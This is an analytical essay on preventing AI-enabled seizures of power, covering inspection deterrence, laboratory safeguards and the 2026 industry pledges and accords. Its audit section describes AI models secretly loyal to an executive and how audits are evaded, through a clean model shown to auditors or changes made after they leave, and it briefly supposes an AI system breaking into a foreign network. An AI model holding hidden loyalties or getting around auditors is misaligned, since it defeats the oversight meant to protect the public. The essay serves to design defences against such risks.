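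Inspection becomes less effective as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to punish a cheat. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of 6, that inspectors catch half of all cheats, and that a country they catch loses 2 in every round until AGI arrives. With ten rounds left, a cheat's expected loss is 10, which outweighs the gain. With two rounds left, the expected loss is only 2, and it would be only 4 even if inspectors caught every cheat. RAND suggests that by then only consequences that last beyond the arrival of AGI may still deter cheating. A deposit or a share of the prize could do this if the winner couldn't cancel it. Fear of a shared catastrophe also deters some cheating, but it is less likely to stop a country that mainly wants to reach AGI first.

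Better technology could ease the dilemma. RAND recommends research on trusted hardware and confidential computing, which can let people check a claim without seeing everything behind it. Rival laboratories might agree on an inspector who reports only whether a system seems to have a hidden loyalty, not how capable it is, though they would still have to trust the test.

### Safeguards inside laboratories

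Forethought's recommended safeguards can reassure rivals as well as prevent coups. A safeguard in the rival's company lowers q for the laboratory head. The same safeguard in her own company lowers s, her chance of success, and gives the rival less reason to fear her. If only she adopts it, she becomes less able to seize control but no less afraid that he will.

*Rules against misuse by leaders* could forbid a chief executive from giving an AI hidden instructions and require several people to approve any change to its loyalties. This would make it harder for one faction to capture a company from inside. If the rules cut s, her chance of success, from 80% to 60%, her threshold would rise from 32% to 54%. They would fail if the people they were meant to restrain could waive them, perhaps by declaring a security emergency, or if they exempted the founder, the person rivals fear most.

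*Audits for secret loyalties* mainly affect q, and their value depends on how many loyalties they would detect. The observer in an earlier example thought a rival 43% likely to be preparing a seizure, above her 32% threshold for striking first. Suppose that any such preparation would involve a secret loyalty. If an audit that detects 80% of secret loyalties finds none, her suspicion should fall to about 13%. If the audit detects only 30%, her suspicion should fall only to about 35%, and she would still strike. An audit can also fail because the company shows the auditors a clean model and uses another, or changes the model after they leave. Frequent checks on the systems in use would help with both problems.

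*Sharing access among several parties* mostly affects s. If courts, legislators and competitors could use systems as good as her own, they could detect and resist a seizure that would otherwise succeed. But a company might share a weaker version, or cut off access at the critical moment. Sharing also gives more people access to powerful AI, and some of them might attempt a seizure themselves. The arrangement works best if each party can defend itself and none can easily take over.

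*Independent evaluators* could lower q by reporting what a rival can't see. In 26 tabletop games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to rival governments. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on laboratories' reports. That is good advice if the danger is a company, but evaluators who report only to the president would be of no use if he is the danger, so some of them should answer to the legislature or the courts.

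Evaluators can also fail without rivals noticing, if they depend on a laboratory for their income or see only what it chooses to show them. If a laboratory suddenly expelled its evaluators, that would at least warn rivals that something had changed, although a dispute over fees could look the same from outside.

### The promises of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", a statement that does not commit his company to any of the proposals.

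The two pledges on evaluators could do more than any other step of that autumn to reduce fear between laboratories, because each company could learn about the other from someone who had been inside it. A rival can easily check whether evaluators have arrived, but to lower q by much, the evaluators would also need to examine systems the company uses only internally, look for hidden loyalties, and report their findings without the company's permission. An evaluator who tests only whether a model can help with cyberattacks could work honestly for years without discovering that it is secretly loyal to the chief executive.

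An agreement between rivals to slow AI development would address the fear of falling behind. Slower progress gives a laboratory that is losing ground more time to bargain and makes a sudden lead less likely. Rivals could fairly easily check whether a company had delayed a release, but the company could still be improving its internal systems. Unless the agreement covered those too, it might hide the lead that the laboratory head worries about.

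On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls. It provides for an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

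Competitors can verify that a company has hired an auditor and set up a committee, but they can't infer much from this about secret loyalties unless the auditor looks for them and publishes the results. A committee of directors may not restrain a determined chief executive either. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal last. The accord also does little for someone who fears the government, since the president chooses the overseer. The main penalty for breaking the accord is embarrassment, a form of tying hands. That might deter a company from quietly dropping its auditor, but not someone who expected to control the country.

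A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. Talks don't let either country verify what the other is building, but they could help officials negotiate inspections later. Regular meetings would also give each side repeated chances to notice if the other's aims changed.

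The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, Chinese officials might take it for the start of an attack. They would have little reason to believe an American explanation by itself, but if the United States also shared its records of the intrusion, Chinese experts could compare them with their own.
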